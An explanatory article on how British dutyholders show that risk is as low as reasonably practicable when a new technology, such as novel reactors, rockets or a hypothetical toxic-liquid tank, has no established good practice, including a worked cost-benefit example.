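# Showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable when a technology has no established good practice

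## What ALARP requires and why good practice usually settles it

In Great Britain, a business whose work puts people at risk must reduce that risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This level is called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The principle applies to everything from warehouse ladders to nuclear reactors, and for most hazards a business can show that it has met the standard by following methods the regulator already accepts. A new technology may have no such methods. Designers of new reactors, pipelines for captured carbon dioxide and hydrogen gas networks have all had to argue that their designs were safe without them. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, may eventually face the same problem.

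### The duty and its enforcers

The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires an employer to protect its employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is the same test that engineers call ALARP. Section 3 extends the protection to other people whom the employer's activities may affect, such as the neighbours of a chemical works. Section 6 adds duties for firms that design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. Designers and manufacturers must carry out any research necessary to discover the risks of their product and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them, so the maker of a novel product cannot leave its customers to discover the dangers. A company or person with any of these duties is called the dutyholder.

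The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the national regulator for workplace safety, and its remit includes pipelines and gas. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the same Act at nuclear sites, where it also attaches conditions to the licence an operator needs under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Both publish the guidance their inspectors use. This guidance is influential, but only a court can make the final decision on whether a dutyholder has complied.

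The meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave a measure out only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore required even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for the regulator's new staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. HSE offers no formula for the cases in between, though it accepts a cost-benefit calculation as one input to the judgement.

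ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, which the regulator reissued in October 2025, summarises the test as two questions for the dutyholder: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do it? Inability to pay is not a valid reason, because ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard whatever its size or resources. The dutyholder need only consider risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within its control or influence, but these risks count even if no harm has occurred.

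The word "gross" has a slightly weaker legal basis than the regulators' guidance suggests. *Baker v Quantum* was a civil claim that reached the Supreme Court in 2011. According to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, the judgment required a disproportion between risk and precaution that "need not be gross", though the justices agreed that the employer must prove the defence of reasonable practicability. ONR has kept the stricter wording, so a dutyholder that wants its regulator's agreement has to meet it.

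### Three bands of risk

How hard a regulator presses depends partly on the size of the risk. HSE traces its framework to Sir Frank Layfield, whose 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. HSE published them in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to work hazards in general. In this scheme "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", means that society will live with a risk for some benefit, so long as it can be confident that someone is controlling the risk properly.

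| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable (or "unacceptable") | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The activity may continue if the dutyholder keeps the risk ALARP and reviews it periodically |
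| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator does not usually press for more, although the legal duty remains |

According to figures HSE gathered around 2000, road accidents killed about 1 in 16,800 people in the United Kingdom each year. Fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning from gas use killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, which puts the average risk from gas in the lowest band. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), the yearly death rate among workers was about 1 in 13,000. HSE also considers accidents that kill many people at once, because an installation capable of causing one may still pose only a small risk to each neighbour. For a single major industrial activity, it proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the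 estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. HSE describes all these numbers as guidelines to be used with common sense.

The legal test is whether the dutyholder has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable, not which band the risk falls into. According to ONR, a risk can be intolerable even though the dutyholder has done everything reasonably practicable, and a risk can be broadly acceptable when the dutyholder has yet to show that it is ALARP. A company therefore does not meet its duty just by calculating a one-in-ten-million chance of death from its new machine. If a cheap guard would lower the risk further, the company must fit it.

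### Safety cases and risk calculations

Operators of the most hazardous installations must set out their reasoning in writing. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Condition 23 of the nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the case must identify the limits and conditions within which the operation stays safe. Major chemical sites produce a similar document, the safety report, under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations. In both regimes the regulator judges the operator's argument. ONR's inspectors choose which parts of the case to examine according to the risk, and they expect more rigour where the hazard is greater.

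Many safety cases contain a quantified risk assessment (QRA). The analyst lists possible accidents, estimates how often each would occur and how many people it would harm, and combines the two estimates into a numerical risk. The result may be the yearly chance of death for a person at a given place, or a curve that plots how often accidents would kill at least a given number of people. Analysts can compare these figures with the limits above, but the figures are rough. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites, warns that estimates of accident frequency may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Where the potential consequences are severe, HSE therefore gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. ONR likewise treats the ALARP judgement as primarily qualitative and uses numbers to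 support it.

### Relevant good practice

Few dutyholders have to weigh cost against risk from first principles. HSE explains that, in the great majority of cases, its inspectors can decide whether a risk is ALARP by comparing the dutyholder's precautions with existing good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as a standard for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when the dutyholder applies it properly to a relevant case. A standard that HSE recognises for one kind of plant may not be relevant to another, which is why the fuller term is "relevant good practice".

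Most good practice is written down. ONR ranks its sources by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes of Practice rank first because they have a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a dutyholder ignored the relevant part of a code, the court will find the dutyholder at fault unless the dutyholder can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A dutyholder that followed the code has done enough to comply with the law on the points the code covers. The regulators' own guidance ranks second, followed by guidance from other government departments, the publications of standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, the agreed guidance of trade federations and professional institutions, and finally unwritten industry practice.

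Before HSE recognises a standard as good practice, it discusses the proposal with employers, trade unions, suppliers and safety professionals, and looks for consensus. HSE must also be satisfied that the standard takes account of the risks to individuals and to society, costs and benefits, and technical feasibility. The standard should remove hazards or control them at source by engineering before it relies on procedures or protective clothing, and it must define the circumstances to which it applies.

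These conditions separate good practice from common practice. An industry's unwritten practice can qualify, but only if it is well defined and established and passes the same examination, so it is not enough that every firm follows it. Good practice also differs from best practice, which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. HSE tells its staff not to enforce a precaution merely because a few employers have adopted it, and it allows a firm that has set itself a stricter standard to relax to the one HSE accepts as ALARP. A young industry in which a few leading companies have written their own safety rules therefore does not yet have good practice in this sense, however demanding those rules are.

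ONR describes good practice as a concept of regulatory policy with no basis in legislation. A dutyholder may choose another approach if it can show that the result is at least as safe, but it cannot normally offer less protection than current good practice would. Good practice changes as knowledge of a hazard grows or controls become cheaper, and a dutyholder has to keep up.

Under HSE's guidance for major-hazard inspectors, where good practice fully meets the ALARP requirement, dutyholders need not explicitly consider individual risk, cost, technical feasibility and the acceptability of the remaining risk for their particular plant, because these were considered when the practice was established. They still have the legal duty and must show that the practice is relevant and up to date. This approach rests on what HSE calls a "working assumption" that the people who adopted the practice struck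 the right balance between cost and risk, and that nothing has since made the practice obsolete.

The reasoning is sound only if the earlier weighing took place, the present case belongs to the class it covered, and the facts have not changed since. In an established industry the first condition is rarely in dispute, and much of the discussion between inspector and dutyholder is about whether the standard fits the plant and whether the firm has applied it well. Relying on good practice saves a great deal of work and lets a small firm use expert judgement that it could not have produced itself. It also rules out some poor arguments. If good practice requires a guard over a machine's moving parts, the owner cannot leave it off on the grounds that ten minutes of exposure a day does not justify the cost.

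### An ordinary case: the pressure vessel

If a steel vessel holding flammable gas under pressure bursts at a chemical works, people may die. Engineers have long built such vessels, and there are several recognised codes for doing so, namely BS EN 13445, the British PD 5500 (formerly BS 5500) and the American ASME VIII. HSE's *Design Codes* describes such codes as covering design, materials, fabrication, inspection and testing. The designer usually sets the design pressure at the point where the relief valve opens, normally 5 to 10 per cent above the working pressure. Designers also make the walls thicker to allow for corrosion. Most codes specify at least 1 millimetre extra, and designers working in carbon steel often allow 2 millimetres, or 4 where they expect severe corrosion. Under both the British and the American code, an independent inspection authority has to be satisfied with the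 design and manufacture. HSE observes that vessels rarely fail outright if they are properly designed, built, operated and maintained.

Without a code, the operator would have to estimate how often a vessel with walls of a given thickness ruptures, how many people would be near it, and what another millimetre of steel would cost, then do the same for every weld, nozzle and valve. The code replaces these estimates with choices its drafters made for the whole class of vessels. HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment* therefore tells inspectors that an operator may describe the initial soundness of its equipment by naming the design code, giving the main design parameters, such as pressure and temperature, and justifying any departures from the code.

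Under the same guidance, a company has more to demonstrate if it did not use a recognised standard. If it used an in-house code, it must show that the code is relevant and explain how it validated the code. If it used no standard, it must show by some other means that the equipment is fit for its purpose and describe the design reviews it carried out. HSE gives novel designs as an example of this second case. The guidance lists dozens of codes for conventional plant but leaves the operator to work out what the demonstration for a novel design should contain.

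Even for the conventional vessel, the design code does not settle everything. The operator still has to keep the vessel within its limits, inspect it and repair it. The code also does not account for how many people live near the site, and HSE concedes that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. Where good practice covers only part of a high-hazard situation, HSE expects the dutyholder to follow it as far as it applies, then identify other measures that would reduce the risk and adopt those that are reasonably practicable.

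Some technologies have much less good practice to comply with. In its guidance for major-hazard inspectors, HSE states that good practice "may not exist for, or be relevant to, some hazards", and that where it does exist it may be too narrow to meet the ALARP standard in full. HSE gives new technology as an example of the first problem. ONR finds the concept of good practice "less helpful for novel or unusual circumstances", where it is usually only the start of a more detailed demonstration. The 1974 Act makes no exception for such cases. The dutyholder must still prove that it could not reasonably have done more, but nobody has yet weighed risk, cost and feasibility for it, and it has to persuade the regulator with other evidence.

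## What makes a technology first of a kind

For ALARP, a technology is first of a kind if relevant good practice does not cover its main hazards, even if it is an old technology put to a new use. A machine with an entirely new purpose raises no special difficulty if its only serious hazard is a moving blade, because standards for guarding blades already exist.

### Marked difference and minor evolution

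To inform its guidance for inspectors on new technologies, ONR hired the engineering company Wood to review how nuclear and other hazardous industries introduce them. The resulting report, *Research Supporting Regulatory Guidance for New Technologies and New Materials* (2020), counts a material or technology as new if nothing of its kind existed before, or if it differs markedly from what came before. A minor evolution of an existing material, or a small change to its manufacturing process, is only a modification. Wood found that step-by-step development, which builds on good practice, had generally succeeded in the nuclear industry and was very likely to meet British regulators' expectations for a safety case. Most genuinely new technologies had not reached maturity.

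Wood sorted its recommendations into 13 themes, including ALARP, research and development, the use of standards, validation, ageing, monitoring, human factors and radioactive waste. It recommended no relaxation of safety standards for new technology. The dutyholder should weigh the new technology against using or adapting an existing one, and should understand how it behaves under fault conditions as well as in normal operation. Trials should raise the risk gradually, starting where possible with laboratory tests or prototypes. Where experimental data are incomplete, the dutyholder should consider adding safety measures to compensate.

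According to Wood, a new technology is very difficult to recognise as good practice until a standards body has written it into a code. Wood's example is hot isostatic pressing, in which a manufacturer fills a steel canister with metal powder, seals it, and applies heat and pressure from all directions until the powder becomes a solid component. The process was already mature in other industries, and design codes already listed the metals. But the codes had developed around traditional manufacturing methods such as forging and casting, and did not cover the same metals in pressed form. Possibly for this reason, nuclear designers made little use of the process until the American Society of Mechanical Engineers began to add it to its codes for a small range of materials. Wood is right that the process is not a new technology, but a nuclear designer still had no code to cite for it. Whether a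 technology is novel for ALARP therefore depends on the industry that wants to use it.

The ONR research also describes two aircraft whose makers mistook a marked difference for a minor evolution. De Havilland gave the Comet, the first jet airliner, more rectangular window frames for appearance, and riveted the window supports instead of gluing them. Cracks started at the rivet holes and spread until fuselages broke up in mid-air. Boeing, which had been revising its 737 since 1968, fitted the Max 8 with larger engines, further forward and higher on the wing. This changed how the aircraft flew, so Boeing added software to push the nose down when a stall threatened. The software relied on a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Both manufacturers changed only part of a design but introduced a kind of failure that earlier experience did not cover. The number of altered parts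 is therefore a poor measure of novelty, and a dutyholder that wants to call a change minor has to show that it brings no new way to fail.

### Four gaps in good practice

When good practice falls short, the evidence a dutyholder should offer in its place depends on the kind of gap. This substitute, called fallback evidence, may be an analysis from first principles, an experiment, a comparison with a known hazard or a limited trial.

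When no standard exists, ONR (2014) tells inspectors in its safety assessment principles to expect an approach derived from the codes for similar equipment that matters as much to safety. If no code is close enough, the dutyholder must use experience, tests, analysis or some combination of them. Nobody has yet listed the ways in which the equipment can fail, so the work has to start with the underlying science. For example, developers of fast reactors, which use liquid metal as a coolant, discovered that the metal in British fuel assemblies swelled in the reactor as tiny voids formed inside it. No committee could have set a limit on this swelling before somebody observed it, and the discovery led other countries to change their choice of materials.

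In other cases a standard exists but was written for a different substance, scale or setting. The dutyholder must find out which of the standard's assumptions still hold and gather new evidence only for those that do not. ONR expects the dutyholder to evaluate whether each code is applicable, adequate and sufficient, and to supplement or modify it where necessary. For example, analysts have methods for estimating how often control-room operators make mistakes. ONR reviewers concluded in 2013 that these methods were probably too optimistic when operators had to diagnose a fault or control the process through a computer. The methods were still useful, but analysts needed new data on how people use screens. A change of scale requires larger tests because a small sample may not behave like the full-sized object. Aircraft makers test a complete airframe, but testing at full size is impractical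 for many large nuclear components.

A standard may also fit the technology but have too short a record behind it. More analysis can only partly make up for this, because some failures take decades to appear. When the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed spent nuclear fuel storage, only a few sites had tried dry storage, and the long record of storage in pools did not necessarily apply to it. Wood suggested that operators make up for such limited data with accelerated ageing tests, sample pieces they can remove and examine, and regular inspection. ONR likewise expects a dutyholder with inadequate reliability data to ensure that it will detect the onset of failure and limit the consequences, for instance by replacing parts after a fixed life. ONR also limits the reliability a dutyholder may claim. If a single cause could disable all the duplicate parts of a simple system, the dutyholder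 should generally claim no better than one such failure in 100,000 demands. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000.

Finally, experts may disagree about which of several standards applies. A designer might propose an ordinary industrial code for a pump when the inspector expects a nuclear one. Test results that satisfy one code do not show that it was the right code, so the dutyholder has to justify its choice by comparing the codes' assumptions about materials, construction and reliability. Picking convenient clauses from both is risky because a code's safety margins may depend on its other requirements. ONR asks dutyholders to avoid combining codes for a single aspect of a component and, if they cannot, to demonstrate that the codes are compatible. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition issued for consultation,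 keeps this rule. Under this edition, the dutyholder should also identify any ambiguity or incompatibility and justify how it resolved the problem, using expert judgement where necessary. An independent reviewer is especially useful here because the dutyholder has an interest in choosing the cheaper code.

### Three hard examples

Chemical plants have long handled hydrogen, with trained staff and standards written for industrial sites. A household kitchen has no such staff, so using hydrogen there is first of a kind.

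Carbon dioxide is familiar from fizzy drinks and fire extinguishers. A pipeline that carries it at high pressure near a town could release far more at once, and people can learn little about that hazard from experience with small quantities.

A small water-cooled reactor is a new product, but operators of larger reactors know its physics well, and existing codes cover many of its parts. Only the features outside those codes need other evidence that their risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Whether the whole reactor counts as first of a kind depends on how much it relies on those features to control its main hazards.

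### A worked example: launching rockets from Britain

Rockets are decades old, but Parliament did not create a licensing system for launches from British soil until the Space Industry Act 2018. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), may license a launch only if the operator has taken all reasonable steps to make the risk to other people and their property ALARP and the remaining risk is acceptable. An operator can borrow some standards from countries with more launch experience, but its own vehicle may have flown rarely or never.

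The CAA's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* (2021) covers the case where standards and good practice are "either less evident or not fully applicable". The applicant must then itself apply the gross disproportion test to each further safety measure, because it has no standard to rely on for that judgement.

The CAA (2024) explains to launch operators how to assess a hazard such as debris from a rocket that breaks up in flight. The applicant first identifies the conditions that matter, such as the wind, which affects how far the debris travels. It then identifies possible causes of the break-up, such as a manufacturing defect or a faulty flow sensor, and constructs a separate accident scenario for each. To estimate the likelihood of each scenario, it may use the launch history of similar vehicles and the reliability of individual components, so some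 data may be available even for a rocket that has never flown. The applicant next models the harm to people and property and combines likelihood with consequences. It must also add up the risks from all the major hazards of the flight into one numerical estimate of the risk of death or serious injury. Because such estimates are very uncertain, the CAA recommends varying the inputs to see which affect the result most and where extra controls may be needed.

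An applicant that adopts an existing standard must explain why it chose it, how it will apply it and how the standard fits into its overall approach to safety. The CAA gives the example of an American standard for flight termination systems, which end the flight of a rocket that goes off course.

The applicant should also explain why it rejected other measures. The CAA wants the study of options to begin with the safest one, not the cheapest. For instance, bending the rocket's path away from a populated area may reduce the payload it can carry, and the applicant may count this loss as a cost. The UK government's 2020 draft *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* states that a cost-benefit analysis alone is not acceptable as an ALARP case. The analysis should support a comparison with good practice.

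The CAA judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable partly by looking at the limits set by other launching countries. The United States and Australia set a limit equivalent to an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. France's limit is one in 50,000. Like HSE's risk bands, these figures do not replace the ALARP test.

The method is weakest for the most novel vehicles, because a cost comparison needs a starting point and a vehicle still under construction has no existing level of safety to improve on. The CAA tells applicants to start from an option they know to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, but does not explain how to find one where good practice is missing. The CAA's *Spaceflight Regulatory Objectives* (2026) allows the regulator to carry out its own inspections or independent analysis, and to reach a verdict of "not satisfied" if the risk is too high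 or the applicant has not supplied enough evidence to judge it.

### The circularity objection

Some nuclear engineers argue that, under rules of this kind, a company needs relevant good practice and operating experience to obtain a licence, but only licensed plants can produce them. If both claims are true, a genuinely new design can never obtain its first licence, however safe it is.

The first premise fails if the regulator accepts other evidence, and ONR's principles allow it to. ONR accepts tests and analysis where no code applies. It says a dutyholder without reliability data should examine all the relevant scientific and technical issues, review precedents from comparable circumstances, obtain an independent assessment where warranted, and keep the case under review as knowledge improves. In the 2026 draft, ONR tells inspectors to consider unusual safety cases on their merits, provided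 that the dutyholder demonstrates an equivalent level of safety. The second premise is also too strong. Wood recommended that a safety case take account of all relevant operating experience, even from a different design of facility. Even if only licensed plants could supply experience of a particular design, the conclusion would not follow, because a first licence does not have to depend on that experience.

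The objection is stronger when it concerns practical difficulty, because other evidence can be hard to obtain. Tests of new fuels and materials often need a research reactor. Where none is available, Wood's research for ONR suggests that the first reactor of a new design may have to serve as the test reactor, with more instruments and a longer commissioning programme than later ones. That reactor also needs a licence. ONR expects its operator to complete as many tests as practicable before any radioactive material enters the plant, and not to rely on commissioning as the main way of finding design errors. The decision to load the first fuel therefore has to rest largely on analysis and on experiments done elsewhere.

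## Arguing from first principles when no standard exists

Without a standard, the dutyholder has to work out what can go wrong, compare possible precautions and decide which are worth their cost. ONR expects this "first-principles approach" wherever a risk is novel or complex, and describes the steps in its ALARP guide, NS-TAST-GD-005. The guide will keep this role even if ONR adopts the 2026 draft of its safety assessment principles, because ONR leaves the case law on ALARP out of that draft and in its separate guidance.

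Suppose a company wants to store a new toxic liquid in a large tank near a housing estate. No code covers the liquid, and the vapour from a ruptured tank could kill 50 people.

### Finding the hazards

The company first has to establish how the liquid could hurt anyone. Drawing on their consulting work for chemical and offshore operators, Rushton and Finch (2018) suggest in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* starting with a "basis of safety", which describes the process and its substances, the causes and consequences of each hazard, the safeguards, and the limits within which the plant is safe. They call a hazard "resident" if it remains after the main design choices. Choosing this liquid makes its toxicity a resident hazard, so the company should look for a harmless substitute before detailed design begins.

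HSE wants designers to consider the plant's whole life cycle. Construction, maintenance and decommissioning may endanger people who are not at risk in normal operation. ONR also asks dutyholders to consider whether a safety measure could create a new danger, for instance by activating when nothing is wrong.

Analysts cannot assess a hazard that nobody has thought of. HSE calls this ignorance and distinguishes it from uncertainty, where people know what could happen but not how likely or how bad it would be. HSE's remedy is to consult widely across disciplines and interested groups, and to publish the reasoning early enough for others to object. This matters more for a new technology, which has few past accidents to alert analysts to its hazards.

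### Starting with the safest option

ONR calls the comparison of possible designs and precautions "optioneering". A study team defines the problem, identifies the people with a stake in it, and sets out the requirements and constraints. It then lists the options, chooses the factors for comparing them, evaluates each option, and records the decision and the reasons for it. If the team rejects every option, it returns to the requirements and constraints.

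As in the CAA's guidance for rocket launches, the list should begin with the safest option, and the company should choose the safest one that is reasonably practicable. The order matters because a team that starts with the safest design has to justify each protection it removes, instead of asking whether each addition to the cheapest design is worth having.

ONR prefers dutyholders to eliminate a hazard, then to reduce it, and then to control it. The company could eliminate the store by making the liquid only as it needs it, or reduce the hazard with a smaller tank. If neither is reasonably practicable, it could build a second wall around the tank to contain a leak. Alarms and evacuation drills rank lower because they depend on people responding in time. ONR also expects the team to consider partial measures, combinations of measures, and quick improvements that could protect people while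 the company builds a better one.

An option that protects one group may endanger another. HSE gives the example of a site that replaces bulk storage with drums, which reduces the risk to the neighbours but increases it for the workers who change the drums over. The company must weigh the added risk against the benefit.

HSE requires the dutyholder to adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. If neither the inspector nor the operator can identify a further measure that looks reasonable, HSE regards the risk as ALARP. It is sensible to stop there for a familiar plant, but for a new technology, a short list of options may only reflect inexperience. ONR expects a more rigorous search where good practice is lacking.

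### Engineering principles that need no code

Some principles of safe design apply to any technology. An inherently safe design relies on its own physical properties to prevent accidents, so it needs less added equipment and fewer procedures. HSE prefers a plant that responds to a fault by staying as it is or moving to a safer condition. Its second choice is a safeguard that is always in place, such as a wall, and its third is equipment that has to start working when the fault occurs.

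In the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, cooling water that turned to steam could, under certain conditions, speed up the nuclear reaction, and the extra heat then produced more steam. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) stated that its nuclear inspectors would not license such a reactor in Britain. An inspector can reject the design for this reason without knowing how often the water would boil, so this kind of reasoning is especially useful when a technology has no accident statistics.

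Designers also provide several layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause an accident. The layers help only if they are unlikely to fail together, so designers duplicate equipment, use different types for the same task and keep them apart. The safety engineer Keith Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, points out that two separate instruments can still share a fault if one poorly trained technician calibrates both. A barrier may also work perfectly in some accidents and not at all in others. For example, the second wall might contain any leak from the invented tank, but be useless if a falling crane broke through both walls.

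Finally, designers leave a margin between the conditions they expect and those that would cause harm. The less they know, the larger the margin should be. For toxic substances, HSE applies safety factors that depend on the severity of the effect, the quality of the data, and whether the data come from animals or laboratory tests rather than people. The company could set an exposure limit for its new vapour this way even if the vapour had never harmed anyone.

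### Justifying what is left out

After the company has chosen its main precautions, it estimates the remaining risk. For nuclear sites, ONR has nine numerical targets for risk to different groups, measured in different ways. Each target has a basic safety level, which a new facility should at least meet, and a stricter basic safety objective, which it should aim for where reasonably practicable.

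The company also needs a reason for each measure it rejects. Rushton and Finch recommend recording the existing precautions, the risk before any improvement, the further measures considered and the decision on each, plus a timescale and a responsible person for each measure adopted. They advise operators to do this before anything goes wrong. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on the dutyholder, and on a strict reading of the *Edwards* judgment only a defence prepared in advance will help.

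A measure may be unsuitable because it would not work in the accidents that matter, or because it would create a greater risk elsewhere. The company can show either by engineering analysis. If its only objection is that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, it has to weigh that cost against the lives the measure could save.

### Putting a price on a further measure

HSE considers cost-benefit analysis useful where good practice does not exist, is out of date or does not clearly fit. In its simplest form, the most that a dutyholder must spend on a measure is:

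**Maximum cost = accident frequency × deaths per accident × years of operation × share of risk removed × value of preventing a death × disproportion factor**

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which the regulator updated in November 2026, gives the current official value of preventing a death as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. The figure is not the price of a particular person's life. When HSE used a value of £1 million in 2001, it explained that this meant an average person would pay about £10 to reduce a risk of death by one in 100,000.

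The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit above which a dutyholder may refuse a safety measure. No court has set its value. According to ONR, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for higher ones. HSE tells its major-hazard inspectors to use at least 10 where a risk is on the verge of being intolerable. The limits of tolerability may change. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce has called for a review of the guidance on them.

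In the invented example, the second wall would cost £1 million and remove 90 per cent of the risk. The company expects to run the plant for 40 years and estimates that the tank will rupture once in 100,000 years, killing 50 people. On average, the wall would prevent 10⁻⁵ × 50 × 40 × 0.9 = 0.018 deaths. At £2,264,000 per death prevented, that benefit is worth £40,752. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to £407,520. The wall would cost more than that, so the company may refuse to build it.

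The frequency is the least certain number in this calculation and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The table shows how the ceiling changes with the frequency and the disproportion factor.

| Frequency of rupture per year | Ceiling with a factor of 2 | Ceiling with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £8,150 | £40,752 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £81,504 | £407,520 |
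| 1 in 10,000 | £815,040 | £4,075,200 |

With a factor of 10, the company must build the wall if the tank ruptures once in 10,000 years, and may refuse if it ruptures once in 100,000. The decision changes at about once in 41,000 years, so a company that estimates once in 100,000 would be wrong to refuse if the true frequency were 2.5 times higher. The range is wider than either column shows, because the disproportion factor should rise with the risk. A company that argued for the lowest frequency could also argue for a factor of 2, which would put the ceiling at £8,150 instead of over £4 million.

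Analysts give less weight to future benefits, and HSE recommends an effective discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year for safety. Applied over all 40 years, this lowers the central ceiling from £407,520 to about £305,000. Including the cost of cleaning up after an accident, which ONR usually considers appropriate, would raise the ceiling. The company may count lost production as a cost of the wall, but if it builds the wall during a shutdown that would have happened anyway, it may count only the production lost on the extra days.

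An analyst who wants a particular answer can often choose inputs that produce it. HSE, like the CAA, advises dutyholders to vary the inputs, especially if they are using the analysis to reject a measure. Neither HSE nor ONR accepts the analysis as the sole argument.

### Precaution when the figures are uncertain

HSE expects the argument to depend less on figures as they become less reliable. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* separates uncertainty about the likelihood of an accident from uncertainty about its consequences. If analysts know both the likelihood and the consequences reasonably well, they can carry out a conventional risk assessment and test its assumptions.

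The more uncertain the likelihood of an accident, the more a company should concentrate on the consequences. In the extreme case, it should assume that the accident will happen. For example, if a company knows how vapour would spread from its tank but has no idea how often the tank will rupture, it should assume a rupture and work out how to protect the neighbours.

If a hazard's consequences are uncertain, analysts should assume specific ones. For example, they may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, which subjects it to very strict controls. The greater the uncertainty, the more the analysis depends on cautious assumptions that nobody can test.

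More data helps when the statistics are sparse, but it will not always solve the problem. Analysts may have chosen the wrong model, for instance of how a crack grows in a pressure vessel. HSE's main safeguards against this are peer review and openness to rival explanations. Some systems are also so sensitive to their starting conditions that nobody can predict what they will do.

HSE invokes the precautionary principle if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, however unlikely, and the evidence is too uncertain to evaluate the possible outcomes with confidence. Analysts then use credible scenarios instead of probabilities. These range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain the evidence is. HSE accepts that scenarios are narrower than a full risk assessment, but considers this tolerable if analysts choose scenarios that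 reflect what could really happen.

The precautionary principle requires a good reason to suspect harm, which prevents people from using it against anything they cannot prove safe. The reason may be a resemblance to a known hazard or a sound theory of how the harm would occur. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence for proposed UK regulations, warns in its *Short guidance note: precautionary principle* that officials who misunderstood the criteria could use them to support almost any intervention. HSE also recognises that unrealistic worst cases can cause needless alarm and disproportionate expense. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, though it gives that lack some weight if it persists after a thorough search.

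For major-hazard sites, HSE applies the precautionary principle to individual measures. Precaution is appropriate if serious harm is plausible and the uncertainty is too great for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure confidently. The £1 million wall meets both conditions, since a rupture could kill 50 people and the cost is well within the range of possible spending ceilings. When uncertainty is large, HSE expects dutyholders to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight. The company should therefore build the wall, unless it can narrow the range enough to justify leaving the wall out.

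A first-principles argument can also show that there is no acceptable way to proceed. HSE says it will consider a ban if it has no confidence that any reasonable measure would control the risk. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen that turns directly from a solid into a vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control.

### Miller's case against prediction

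Miller considers even this limited use of numbers a mistake because he thinks nobody can predict the frequency of a rare accident well enough to support a legally sound demonstration of ALARP. The rupture of a particular tank, unlike road accidents, is too rare to provide real statistics, so a computer model's estimate of its frequency is a guess even when it is given to three significant figures.

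Miller lists eight errors in such models. Most leak data, for example, come from small leaks, which have different causes from the large ones that lead to disasters. Analysts multiply probabilities as though failures were independent, and apply average failure rates to plants with known peculiarities. He cites a controlled study in which consultants' predictions of risk varied by a factor of 10,000. If the figures in the invented example were that unreliable, the range of ceilings would be too wide to base a decision on.

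Miller's main example is the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, in which a train passed a signal at danger and 31 people died. The industry had earlier rejected an automatic system that should have prevented the crash, partly because an analysis put its cost at 3.1 times its benefit. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that analysis sound. The signal stood on a curve just beyond a low bridge, and electrification equipment partly hid it from drivers. Miller argues that nobody could have reliably quantified these defects and that they could have raised the risk enormously.

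A single crash cannot prove a frequency estimate wrong, and Miller concedes that this one could have been chance. The hidden signal is better evidence for his view, because it shows that an average can conceal a known danger at one location. The ratio of 3.1 was also a weak basis for refusal. It exceeds the factor of 2 suggested for low public risks but is far below the 10 suggested for high ones, so the decision depended on a judgement about how dangerous the railway was.

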